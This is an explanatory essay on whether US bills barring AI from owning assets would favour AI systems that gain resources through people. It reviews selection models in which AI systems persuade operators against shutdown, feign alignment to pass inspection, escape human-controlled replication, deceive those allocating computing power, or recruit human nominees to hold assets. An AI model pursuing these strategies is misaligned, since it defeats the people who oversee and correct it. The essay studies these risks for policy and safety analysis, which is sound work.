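# Does barring AI from owning assets favour AI that works through people?

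## What an asset ban forbids, and how selection acts on AI systems

An asset ban is a rule that an artificial intelligence (AI) system may not own, or may not control, money or other property. Since 2022 four US states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, the status that lets a human or a corporation hold rights and owe duties. Legislators in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin have proposed bills that would also bar AI systems from owning property or holding office in a company.

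An AI system with money can pay for the computers it runs on, buy services and hire people, so it is more likely to keep running and spread than a system without money. Whether an asset ban makes AI safer therefore depends on whether it removes this advantage or shifts it to systems with other traits and, if it shifts it, whether those traits are more dangerous than ownership would have been. Such traits include skill at recruiting nominees (people who hold title to an asset while someone or something else decides how it is used), at persuading the people the system works for, and at trading in things other than money.

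### The laws and the bills

The earliest of the laws, Idaho's, had little to do with AI. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a law review article, Representative Tammy Nichols warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves when she proposed it in 2022. The resulting section of the Idaho Code, *Personhood Status* (2023), lists AI with environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, all of which "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". North Dakota followed in 2023. The Utah Legislature (2024) barred government bodies from granting legal personhood to an AI system or recognising it in one. Utah's definition of personhood includes the rights of "a person other than an individual", so the law rules out corporate as well as human legal status for AI. In April 2026, Tennessee changed the definition of "person"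 in its state code to exclude AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *HB 849*.

These four laws only deny AI systems legal personhood. That implicitly bars them from owning property, because only a person can hold title, but AI systems could not own property before the laws passed either. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary that opposes the laws, argues that they have almost no immediate effect apart from stopping judges from recognising AI persons through case law. Corporations keep their legal status. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, notes that Idaho and Utah both took care to preserve it, so a company in either state can still own whatever an AI system manages on its behalf.

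Explicit asset bans appear only in bills, and most of those bills have failed. Missouri had several. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* contained a property clause, but a House committee unanimously rejected the bill in May 2026. The Columbia Missourian quoted one opponent who complained that nobody had made clear how the state would enforce it. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* summarises a House version with the same clause, which lapsed when the legislature adjourned, according to Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026), a tracker of AI law. Wisconsin's bill did not become law. Ohio's House Bill 469 had three committee hearings in October and November 2025, and as of July 2026 the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page listed no others. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the two-year session ends at the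 end of 2026.

Other states have considered bills that concern personhood alone. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it then stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2029* (2025) would have denied personhood to AI along with weather, plants and astronomical objects. FastDemocracy's *HB 2029* lists no action after the bill went to a committee in February 2025. South Carolina's bill copies the same list from Utah. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* listed it as pending in June 2026, but also listed Tennessee's bill as pending weeks after it became law, so the South Carolina entry may be out of date. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported in September that a Democratic representative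 in Kentucky was introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot serve as a shield from criminal liability.

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a longer report on bills in twelve states, traces the bills to religious belief, fear that companies will blame their software for harm, concern for children who use chatbots, and hostility towards legal rights for rivers and forests. It also raises the possibility that personhood would let AI systems accumulate resources legally, but does not present this as one of the sponsors' motives. The sponsors were not thinking about which AI systems would spread, so if an asset ban changes what kind of AI system prospers, that will be a side effect.

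### Title and control in Ohio House Bill 469

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* shows what a legislature might mean by an asset ban, and the Missouri bills use nearly the same words. The bill would stop Ohio from recognising an AI system as able to own, control or hold title to property of any kind, including digital assets, financial accounts, intellectual property and real estate. Assets that an AI system has produced or manages would belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". A separate section would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company or partnership, and would make any such appointment void.

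The property section involves both title and control. Title is legal ownership, and control is the practical power to decide what happens to an asset. The owner usually has both, but can keep title while letting somebody else decide. Suppose a woman opens a brokerage account and authorises an AI system to trade with it. She has title, so she owes the tax, her creditors can reach the money, and her heirs will inherit it. The system has control for as long as she leaves the authorisation in place. If she stops reading the statements, she still has full title, but almost all the control has passed to the software.

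On the more natural reading, House Bill 469 would not forbid that arrangement. It denies AI systems title and any legal right to control property, but does not stop people from giving them practical control. The sentence containing the word "controlling" governs whom courts, registries and banks may treat as an owner or controller, and the bill contains no penalty for a person who gives an AI system the password to an account. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the legislature's official summary, also treats the sentence as a list of statuses that an AI system may not hold. The rest of the bill assumes that AI systems will go on handling property. The attribution clause covers assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system", which would be an odd phrase in a law that forbade AI systems to manage assets, and another section obliges owners to supervise any system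 whose outputs could affect property. A court could still take the stricter view, which the word "controlling" supports, and treat the woman's authorisation as invalid.

The Missouri Senate's version came closer to addressing practical control. Besides including the same property clause, it barred AI systems from having "final decision-making authority" over matters that call for fiduciary judgment, meaning judgment exercised on behalf of others, such as approving a company's large transactions. Under that rule a board could not let software make these decisions, but it could approve everything the software recommended, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the board had used its own judgment. Some opponents of AI personhood now treat control as a separate issue. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that making AI systems legal persons would be disastrous, and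 they separately recommend control by natural persons.

The attribution clause names the person responsible for development, deployment "or" operation, and these are often different people. A trading agent might run on a large laboratory's model, inside a start-up's product, under instructions from a customer. All three fit the clause, and the bill does not rank them. Its definition of "owner" is just as wide, covering anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates the system. This breadth makes it harder for everyone involved to disclaim responsibility for harm, but it leaves open who ends up with the money and so who decides how to use it.

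### Variation, inheritance and unequal copying

Selection makes some traits more common because people or circumstances copy, fund or keep running the systems that have them. The idea comes from biology but doesn't require genes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes three conditions for selection from the geneticist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must propagate faster than others. When all three hold, the mix of traits in the population shifts.

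A small difference in copying rates is enough to make one design much more common than another. Suppose two designs of trading agent start out equally common, and every 100 running copies of the first become 120 a month later, while every 100 copies of the second remain 100. After ten months, the first design makes up about 86 per cent of all copies. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. To work, an asset ban must change these copying rates.

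What varies and how it is copied depend on whether one looks at models or prompts. A model is a trained network. Models differ in their training, but they inherit much from their predecessors, because developers either adjust an existing model or train a new one using the architecture, data and training environments that worked last time. Hendrycks counts both as inheritance, because the theory requires only that new models resemble earlier ones. A lineage is a group of systems that share an inherited design, such as a model family. Inheritance is simpler for prompts, the written instructions that steer a model. People copy prompts word for word, change a line, and drop the ones that disappoint them.

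An agent is a model with a prompt, tools and perhaps a memory or an account, set to work on a task. Operators launch more copies of agents that perform well and shut down those that cost too much. Companies also vary and copy one another. A firm that does well with a certain AI system grows and expands its use of that system, and its rivals imitate the arrangement. A lineage of agents can therefore succeed, and its traits spread, even if no single agent lasts long. For example, an agent that runs for an afternoon and earns its operator a profit may lead to a thousand more like it the next day.

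Developers select AI systems by choosing which version of a model to release and which behaviour to reward in training. Customers select them by choosing what to pay for. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer, which Microsoft made hard to avoid. People left it anyway as it grew slow and insecure, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Investors decide which companies can afford to train another model. An agent's own earnings could also drive selection. If an agent could keep what it earned and spend it on computing power, it could pay for its own copies without approval from a developer, customer or investor.

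An asset ban directly affects only that last route. Under a clause like Ohio's, the earnings go to the responsible person, who may spend them on a house or on more copies of the agent. How much difference the ban makes therefore depends on what that person decides and how far the agent can influence the decision.

### Hendrycks's argument and the breeding objection

Hendrycks uses the theory to argue that competition will favour selfish AI systems. A system is selfish in this sense if it behaves in ways that increase its own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not it has any intentions. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armies under competitive pressure will adopt whatever works best and remove human checks that slow it down. Together with this, the argument relies on the claim that natural selection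 tends to produce selfish behaviour, as it did in lions that kill the cubs of rival males.

The argument linking the claims is that agents with more options have a competitive advantage. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything that an agent told never to break it can do, and it does better on the few occasions when an undetected breach would help. A company that uses the more scrupulous agent becomes less competitive, and in time it switches agents or shrinks. Hendrycks expects the same pressure to reward agents that resist shutdown and gather influence.

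Selection on AI systems depends only partly on money. Hendrycks lists traits that could help an AI system propagate: being useful to its user, merely appearing useful, preserving itself, and seeking power, which includes acquiring resources. Appearing useful depends on what the user believes. His examples of self-preservation also involve influencing people. The system persuades its operators that an easy off-switch would make it unreliable, or it becomes so bound up with their work or wellbeing that turning it off would hurt them. If he is right, selection already favours skill with people, and an asset ban could at most strengthen that pressure.

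Hendrycks's evidence is weaker than his theoretical argument. His main historical case is the move from programs such as Deep Blue, the chess computer whose explicit rules engineers could inspect, to deep learning systems that perform better but that nobody fully understands. This is a fair example of competition eroding transparency, which is a safety property, but it does not show selfish behaviour spreading from one generation of AI systems to the next. Hendrycks also does not estimate how strong the selection is compared with developers' efforts to train against it, and he allows that coordination between companies and countries could prevent the outcome.

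One objection is that the process he describes looks more like breeding than natural selection. People decide which AI systems to build, buy and switch off, much as farmers decide which animals to keep. Breeders have produced calm cattle and dogs that take orders, and nobody expects a dairy herd to evolve to harm the farmer. Lions and parasites, by contrast, evolved without anyone selecting them for good behaviour. On this view, if developers and customers want honest and obedient systems and copy only those, selection will make AI systems more honest and obedient, and stronger selection will increase the effect.

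Hendrycks accepts that people oversee AI development but argues that their oversight will not settle the outcome. Much of his argument still holds when AI development is compared to breeding. Breeders compete, and one who turns down a profitable animal on principle may lose the farm to a neighbour who does not. They also select on traits they can see. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces unintentionally produced dogs that struggle to breathe. In AI training, the visible trait is an answer that the human judge approves of, and Hendrycks points out that rewarding approval can produce a system that tells people what they expect to hear. He adds that human choice will matter less once AI systems design their own successors.

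The breeding objection is therefore strong for traits that people can observe and are free to refuse, and weak for traits that stay hidden or that competition makes too hard to give up. An asset ban makes selection more like breeding because it stops an agent from paying for its own copies, which should reassure anyone who trusts the people choosing. But a language model, unlike a farm animal, can argue for its own selection, and the more its future depends on people's decisions, the more it gains from being good at persuading them.

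### Gains from resources that a system does not own

An AI system can benefit from money it has never owned. In the most common and most innocent case, customers pay a developer for access to a model, and the developer spends the income on running more copies and training a successor. The model's lineage grows, while a person or company owns every dollar throughout. No asset ban proposed so far would prohibit this.

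Delegation gives an AI system more say in how a company's assets are used. Hendrycks expects companies to give AI agents open-ended goals, along with access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. The company, as the agent's principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts), keeps title to everything, but the agent decides what to buy. It may choose tools, data or computing power that make it better at the task, which also makes the company more likely to keep using it. This requires no theft or deception, because the agent is spending the budget on the job.

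An agent that makes its operator rich gives the operator a reason to run it longer and launch more copies. A clause like Ohio's strengthens that reason by confirming that the gains belong to the operator. Dependence has a similar effect, even without profit. A firm that has forgotten how to do its accounts without a particular system will keep paying for it even if a better one appears.

The AI Frontiers commentary also observes that the exclusion laws do not address whether non-persons may run a corporation, so AI agents might direct a company that holds assets as a legal person. Ohio's bar on AI officers is an attempt to prevent this, though it is easier to apply to formal appointments than to an AI's influence over the people appointed. The same commentary concedes that a sufficiently powerful AI system might gather wealth without any legal status. Things other than money can also help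 a system persist, such as access to computing power, a good reputation, or information that somebody wants.

These routes require different degrees of cooperation from people. A subscriber only has to keep paying a monthly bill. An operator who reinvests an agent's profits has to choose to do so, but may have ordinary commercial reasons. A nominee who holds an account for an AI system has to agree to something unusual, perhaps illegal, and keep agreeing to it. If people will cooperate with a system only as subscribers do, it will gain from their resources as far as it is useful to them, or seems to be. A system that can secure a nominee's cooperation has something close to its own property.

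## How a ban changes which traits spread

An asset ban lowers the total resources that AI systems gain and changes which traits bring in the most. It could therefore leave AI systems poorer while favouring the ones that are good with people. AI systems cannot own property under current law, so the comparison is between a future where the law lets them own assets and one where it still bars them.

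### A system with two ways to gain

The following example is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An AI system has one unit of effort to divide between owning assets and recruiting people who control assets. It puts x into owning and y into recruiting, with x + y = 1, and its total gain is

A√x + B√y

A and B determine how much each activity yields for a given effort. The square roots give diminishing returns, so doubling the effort on recruiting less than doubles the gain through people.

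At the best split, a little more effort would add the same gain from either activity. The gain rises at the rate A/(2√x) with effort on owning and B/(2√y) with effort on recruiting. Setting these rates equal gives y/x = B²/A², so recruiting gets a share B²/(A² + B²) of the effort, and the total gain is √(A² + B²).

Suppose that A is 1 and B is 0.5 when AI systems may own assets, and that a somewhat leaky ban cuts A to 0.2.

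| | Ownership allowed (A = 1) | Ban (A = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on recruiting | 20% | 86% |
| Gain from owning | 0.894 | 0.074 |
| Gain through people | 0.224 | 0.464 |
| Total gain | 1.118 | 0.539 |

The ban halves the total gain but doubles the gain through people. The gain from owning falls by 0.82, and the gain through people rises by 0.24. With these numbers, the ban does more harm than good only if a unit gained through people is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as a unit gained by owning.

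The shift can happen without any AI system working out how best to split its effort. For example, one fixed design might spend 20 per cent of its effort on recruiting and another 86 per cent. When AI systems may own assets, the first gains 1.118 and the second 0.836. Under the ban, the first gains 0.402 and the second 0.539. If operators copy whichever design gains more, the ban causes the second to spread instead of the first.

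The example assumes that effort is scarce. Effort could stand for training time, an agent's working hours or anything else that a system cannot use twice. If a more capable model were better at both activities, with no trade-off between them, a ban would remove the gain from owning assets and leave the gain from working through people unchanged.

### When recruiting costs money

Owning and recruiting are substitutes in that example, because when one becomes less rewarding, more effort goes into the other. They could also be complements, with each making the other more productive. For example, an AI with money can recruit more people by buying advertising and gifts and by paying recruiters.

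If recruiting works only in proportion to the money behind it, the gain through people is 0.5√y multiplied by the gain from owning, A√x. When A is 1, the best split gives recruiting 13 per cent of the effort, and the gain through people is 0.170. Cutting A to 0.2 leaves the split unchanged, because A now multiplies both gains, and the gain through people falls to 0.034. In this case the ban cuts both gains by 80 per cent, so the worry about recruiting disappears.

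Which case is more realistic probably depends on who the system is trying to recruit. A stranger will usually want payment, although a nominee might take a fee out of the assets he is about to hold, so the system would need little money at the start. The system can approach an operator who already talks to it every day without paying anything. A ban should therefore be most effective against recruitment that starts with a payment, and least effective against a system's influence over the people it already works for.

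### Lo and Zhao's penalty model

In the two-channel example, a ban lowers the return to owning assets. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model something closer to enforcement, in which people inspect AI systems and restrict the replication of those they judge to be "self-directed", meaning they spend their resources on their own replication and none on serving people. People might restrict a system by limiting its deployment, reducing its computing power or ending its training.

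A penalty π is the fraction of its copies that a system loses when inspectors judge it self-directed. Inspectors make mistakes about either kind of system with probability ε. An unpenalised self-directed system leaves m copies in the next generation. The model has four heritable types, each with its own growth factor, which is the number of copies it leaves per generation:

- **Self-directed** systems replicate and accept the risk of a penalty. They grow by m[1 − (1 − ε)π].
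- **Compliant** systems serve people at a cost c, and inspectors sometimes penalise them by mistake. They grow by m(1 − c)(1 − επ).
- **Display** systems stay self-directed but pay a cost c_D to pass as aligned. They grow by m(1 − c_D).
- **Escape** systems pay a cost c_E to replicate outside the channels that people control. They grow by m(1 − c_E).

Compliant systems outgrow self-directed ones only if the penalty is above a lower limit:

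π > c / (1 − 2ε + cε)

They outgrow display and escape systems only if it is below an upper limit:

π < (min(c_D, c_E) − c) / (ε(1 − c))

The penalty has a lower limit because serving people uses resources, so a system loses less by taking a light penalty than by complying. It has an upper limit because inspectors sometimes penalise compliant systems by mistake, while display and escape systems never suffer the penalty, so a high enough penalty makes honest compliance the worse choice.

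In Lo and Zhao's worked case, compliance reduces growth by 10 per cent before penalties, display by 15 per cent and escape by 20 per cent, and inspectors are wrong 10 per cent of the time. Compliant types grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. The table gives each type's growth factor divided by m.

| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
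| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Winner | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

The range of penalties at which compliance wins is sensitive to the quality of inspection. If the error rate in this case fell to 0.05, the upper limit would rise above 1, and no penalty would be too severe. If it rose to 0.3, the lower limit would exceed the upper one, and compliance would not win at any penalty. Reducing the burden of display from 0.15 to 0.11 would also leave no penalty at which compliance wins. Display is presumably less of a burden for a system that gets better at seeming harmless, so a penalty that works on today's systems might favour display in later ones.

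Lo and Zhao do not discuss asset bans, but their penalty can be interpreted as one, and display as winning people over. On this reading, a self-directed system builds up assets for its own use and grows less when a court or bank finds them. A compliant system lets its principal own the assets. A display system has a person hold them under what looks like ordinary ownership, and an escape system keeps them out of reach, perhaps in a cryptocurrency wallet that only it has the keys to. A mild ban would then change little, and a severe one would favour systems that have people willing to hold assets for them.

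This interpretation has a serious weakness, because Lo and Zhao's penalty falls mostly on systems that fail to serve people, whereas an asset ban applies to every AI system, harmless or not. The ban is no better than a coin toss at identifying systems that benefit people, so its error rate is one half. At that rate, the penalty shrinks the self-directed and compliant types by the same proportion, and the self-directed type always outcompetes the compliant type because it does not bear the burden of serving people. An asset ban can therefore favour systems that obey it, but it cannot by itself favour systems that are good for people, which has to be done by customers, developers or other rules.

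In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned about AI systems that can evolve. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they hold that any imperfect control on AI reproduction will select most strongly for escaping it. They compare this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics. In Lo and Zhao's model, however, imperfect control can favour compliance, provided that evading it is a greater burden than complying and the penalty is moderate. The disagreement is partly about how quickly evasion gets easier. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think it will, because developers select AI systems for intelligence, which helps with deception. Farmers, by contrast, selected animals for traits such as milk yield that have no bearing on who controls the herd.

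### After a ban ends

A legislature can repeal a ban, or a court can strike it down. Lo and Zhao also model what happens when controls on replication end. In their model, whatever mix of types the controls produced, the population moves towards the type that grows fastest under the rewards people still offer, as long as some systems of that type remain. If nothing rewards service to people any longer, the least aligned type still present takes over.

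In their example, serving people reduces a system's growth by 5 per cent, and people help AI systems indiscriminately. Over the fifty AI generations that pass in one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed systems falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7 per cent, of its starting value.

The change can also be much slower. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people went on favouring aligned systems to some degree. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the average share of aligned behaviour stayed at 0.87 or higher throughout the first human generation. It eventually fell towards values between 0.20 and 0.48, but the median time to get close to them ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. A legislature that repealed a control and checked the results a few years later might see well-behaved systems and wrongly conclude that the control had never been necessary.

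Display systems would not need time to change after an asset ban was repealed, because they were self-directed all along. If display amounts to nominee ownership, repeal would let them take title to the assets their nominees had held. They would also keep any influence over people they had gained under the ban.

### How strong, heritable and fast selection must be

A ban can favour a trait without making it common. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out the Price equation, which biologists use to work out how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

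change in the average of z = Cov(f/⟨f⟩, z) + average change in z between parent and offspring

Here z is the trait, such as skill at recruiting people, f is the number of copies a system leaves, and ⟨f⟩ is the average number. The covariance term measures selection and is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies than average. The other term measures transmission, which for AI systems includes everything developers change when they build the next version.

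A ban can favour recruiting in a second way, even if effort is not scarce, because the covariance depends on relative success. Suppose skill at owning and skill at recruiting vary independently. A ban leaves the gains from recruiting unchanged but lowers the average success they are measured against. If income from owned assets would have paid for half of all growth in AI systems, a ban that eliminated that income would double the strength of selection for recruiting. If it would have paid for 1 per cent, selection would become only about 1 per cent stronger.

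Customers and investors now pay for nearly all the computing power that AI systems use, so an asset ban prevents little accumulation and adds little pressure to recruit people. Both effects would grow if AI systems would, without a ban, start paying for their own computing power with assets they owned.

The two skills may not vary independently. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, found that selecting for one trait can also change another. They set up markets of twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic questions. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their prompts. In one market, each agent earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt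 was a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

After 25 rounds, the average answer had shrunk from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy had dropped from 37 per cent to 10 per cent. Accuracy fell because agents that wrote less worked less carefully, not because the market penalised accuracy. In another market, which fined wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94 per cent. When the experimenters removed agents at random, accuracy drifted upwards, so rewording alone does not explain the fall.

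The result complicates predictions about a ban. If general shrewdness helps a system both own assets and recruit people, then letting AI systems own assets would also spread recruiting skill, and a ban would remove some of that pressure. If being good at one makes a system worse at the other, a ban would favour recruiting even more than it would if the skills were independent. The experiment does not settle which is true, and its arithmetic prompts are very different from the task of recruiting nominees.

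The same experiment shows how fast selection on prompts can be. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every agent left after 25 rounds descended from a single founder. Selection on whole models is slower. Lo and Zhao count each cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year, as one generation.

In the paper's worked case, with a penalty of 0.9, display systems that are initially outnumbered a hundred to one by self-directed systems overtake them within four generations. From the same starting ratio, they need about 124 generations, or 31 to 124 years, to overtake compliant systems, because their advantage is under 4 per cent. A severe ban could therefore drive out open ownership quickly but leave honestly compliant systems and display systems competing for decades. For much of that time, whichever of the two was more common when the ban began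 would remain more common. If each generation were instead a daily prompt revision by operators, 124 generations would take about four months.

Inheritance is the weakest point in the argument. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that AI development is only marginally Darwinian. Developers borrow improvements from rival lineages, replace whole designs at once and choose changes with some idea of what they will do. These practices make the transmission term in the Price equation large. For example, if selection raises average skill at recruiting by two points a generation and retraining lowers it by three, the average falls by one point a generation. Boudry and Friederich add that deception could evolve by Darwinian selection only if it built up over many generations without designers ever selecting against it effectively, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

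Their objection works well for traits that developers see as faults, but less well for persuasiveness, which many customers want in a sales agent or a tutor and developers have little reason to train away. Inspection also has limits. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare and catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but an AI system, unlike a dog, may behave differently because it has recognised a test.

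These disputes are hard to settle without measurements. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess a deployed system's ability to evolve before deciding to control its replication. Lo and Zhao present their own thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

### Whether the same traits would spread without a ban

AI agents already face much of the pressure to win people over, even without a ban. Hendrycks, whose argument assumes no asset ban, expects some agents to take on human traits that appeal to compassion. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models how selection shapes an agent's behaviour, mainly in an environment where the agent's users supply the rewards.

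The clearest argument comes from Harris's model, in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each successor gets. A system's fitness is the computing power it receives. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper bound, and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that goes on copying itself unchanged, the population's average fitness approaches the highest that any reachable design could attain. If deceiving the people who allocate computing power adds to fitness beyond what real usefulness contributes, evolution favours both usefulness and deception. AI systems in the model never own anything, so these results don't depend on a ban. An asset ban would keep the real world closer to the model, with people as the only source of growth.

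Other writers see the same pressure and find it mostly reassuring. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering. It sees the danger instead in chatbots that confirm people's unrealistic beliefs. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry also describes strong pressure from companies, regulators and consumers for obedient systems. Boudry adds that one selfish type of AI is less likely to take over because different customers breed AI for different purposes.

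Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception works. This may be true of a single lie, but it is harder to defend for a general tendency to please, since customers renew subscriptions to systems they like, and Boudry himself says AI systems are sycophantic because people select them for it. Selection can also change a population whose members have no stake in the outcome. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the rules of their market, yet the population still changed.

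Skill at pleasing a principal would therefore probably spread with or without a ban. A ban adds a reason to find nominees, people who hold title on the system's behalf, because a system that could hold title itself would have little use for them. This extra pressure is narrower than a general push towards persuasion, though the persuasive skill that is already rewarded would make nominees easier to find.

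A ban also makes it harder for an AI system to pay for copies of itself, a benefit that the two-channel example leaves out. Boudry and Friederich most fear AI "going feral", with systems that copy themselves unsupervised and compete for computing time and money. However, Müller and colleagues point out that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them replicate. A person won over by a system can rent the computers in his own name.

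## What happened after earlier financial restrictions

No state has yet enforced an explicit ban on AI systems owning assets, so evidence on how well one would work has to come from other restrictions. Some of the best-documented cases are in finance. For almost a century US regulators have limited what banks may pay and lend, and economists have measured how much of the business moved to another form, place or firm. This movement is called displacement. Both its size and the harm it did have varied a good deal.

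### Kane's regulatory dialectic

In *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil* (1977), the economist Edward Kane described regulation as a cycle, known as the regulatory dialectic. People who dislike a market outcome persuade politicians to impose a control. The control blocks trades that others still want to make, so anyone who finds a way to make them earns a profit. Kane calls the legal ways avoidance and the illegal ways evasion. Legislators treat both as a challenge to their authority and extend the control, and firms then look for ways around the new rules.

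Kane compares the effect to squeezing a balloon, which pushes the air to another part. Under Prohibition, Americans could legally get alcohol on a medical prescription, but much of the demand went to bootleggers. The government could not regulate them, and their liquor was often poor and sometimes dangerous.

Controls tend to become less effective over time, because loopholes take time to find and news of them takes time to spread. Firms also devote more resources to avoiding controls than regulators devote to enforcing them. In Kane's words, firms' staff "outclass, outnumber, and outwork" civil servants, who have almost no personal stake in the result. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, hypothesised that bank managers adapt better than regulators on average. He also hypothesised that rapid change makes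 firms respond sooner and agencies later, so innovation can overwhelm the rules if change is fast enough.

Kane was arguing against government control of lending and chose examples of controls that had failed. He allows that a control can last if the community strongly disapproves of what it forbids. A ban on AI owning assets might meet that condition, since few people seem to want software to own houses. But early popularity is a poor guide to whether support will last. All but two US states ratified Prohibition, and its support collapsed within fourteen years.

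### Interest-rate ceilings and money market funds

In 1933 Congress banned interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and told the Federal Reserve to cap interest on savings deposits, which it did in a rule called Regulation Q. Many people blamed the Depression partly on banks that had competed too hard for deposits and then made reckless investments to pay for them.

For three decades the caps hardly mattered. According to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government, generally paid less than 0.25 per cent in 1936, while banks could pay up to 2.5 per cent on savings. Few banks wanted to pay more than the cap, so few had a reason to avoid it. By 1966, however, Treasury bills paid nearly 5 per cent. An asset ban passed today would probably also matter little at first, because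 few AI systems would yet gain much from owning anything. A few years with little avoidance would therefore be weak evidence that the ban would hold up later.

Banks first responded by paying depositors in kind. They gave away toasters and umbrellas, processed cheques below cost and promised good customers cheap loans. Regulators restricted the gifts almost from the start, but Kane points out that they could not outlaw favourable service without interfering in ordinary dealings between banks and their customers. By 1973 regulators had also removed the interest-rate caps on certificates of deposit of $100,000 or more. Small savers could not escape the caps so easily, because the minimum purchase of Treasury bills had been $10,000 since 1969 and most other short-term investments required far more.

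Money market funds gave them a way around the restrictions. A fund pools many small sums to buy Treasury bills, large bank deposits and short-term company debt. Cook and Duffield, in *Money Market Mutual Funds* (1979), report that the first fund opened to the public in 1972 and that most funds accepted initial investments of between $500 and $5,000. Most also let investors write cheques for $500 or more, which made a fund a fairly close substitute for a bank account.

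The funds grew fastest when the caps cost savers most. In late 1977 and early 1978 the funds paid about one percentage point more than a savings account could, and gained about $0.5 billion a month. By January 1979 the gap was more than four points, and they were gaining over $2 billion a month. The table gives further figures from Kane, from testimony to Congress by Volcker (1981), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, and from Wells (1983), in *Financial Deregulation*, a briefing for members of Congress.

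| Date | Assets of money market funds | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| December 1975 | $3.7 billion | About 35 funds were operating |
| March 1980 | $60 billion | Congress voted to phase out the caps on savings by 1986 |
| June 1981 | $120 billion | Volcker asked for new rules on the funds |
| November 1982 | Over $230 billion | Banks could not yet offer a matching account |
| March 1983 | $182 billion | Banks had offered one for over three months |

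Henderson, in *To Regulate or Not to Regulate*, argues that regulators narrowed later policymakers' choices when they decided in 1976 not to limit the funds, which were then about a sixtieth of their 1982 size. When the government briefly imposed reserve requirements on the funds in 1980, managers adjusted by "cloning" them. Volcker told Congress that strict controls would soon lead the same subcommittee to hold hearings on the next invention. He then asked for a milder control, reserve requirements on fund shares that people used like current accounts.

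The funds shrank only when banks were free to compete with them. In October 1982 Congress ordered regulators to authorise a bank account equivalent to a money market fund. The account had no interest cap and a minimum of $2,500, according to the San Francisco Fed's *New Deposits* (1983). It generally came with federal deposit insurance, which the funds lacked. By mid-March 1983 savers had put almost $319 billion into the new accounts, and by the end of the month the funds had lost about a fifth of their assets. Much of the $319 billion must have come from outside the funds, including from older accounts at the same banks.

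Money market funds recovered from the setback, and by 2024 they held over $6 trillion, according to Financial History (2024). The industry had grown in response to caps on savings rates, but it was larger than ever decades after those caps ended.

The caps did not cause all of this growth. Cook and Duffield cite a survey from the end of 1978 in which institutions, mostly bank trust departments and companies, held 54 per cent of fund shares. These institutions could generally buy the same investments directly. The average individual account was $11,905, enough to buy a Treasury bill. Funds offered even these investors lower costs and less risk than they could get on their own. Some trust departments used the funds to avoid a different rule, a New York law that made it burdensome to run their own pooled funds. Cook and Duffield also suggest that funds became practical only when computers made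 it cheap to keep records of so many small transactions. Kane (1991), in *Regulatory Competition and the “Generic” Financial-Services Firm*, named technological change as the main force reshaping financial markets.

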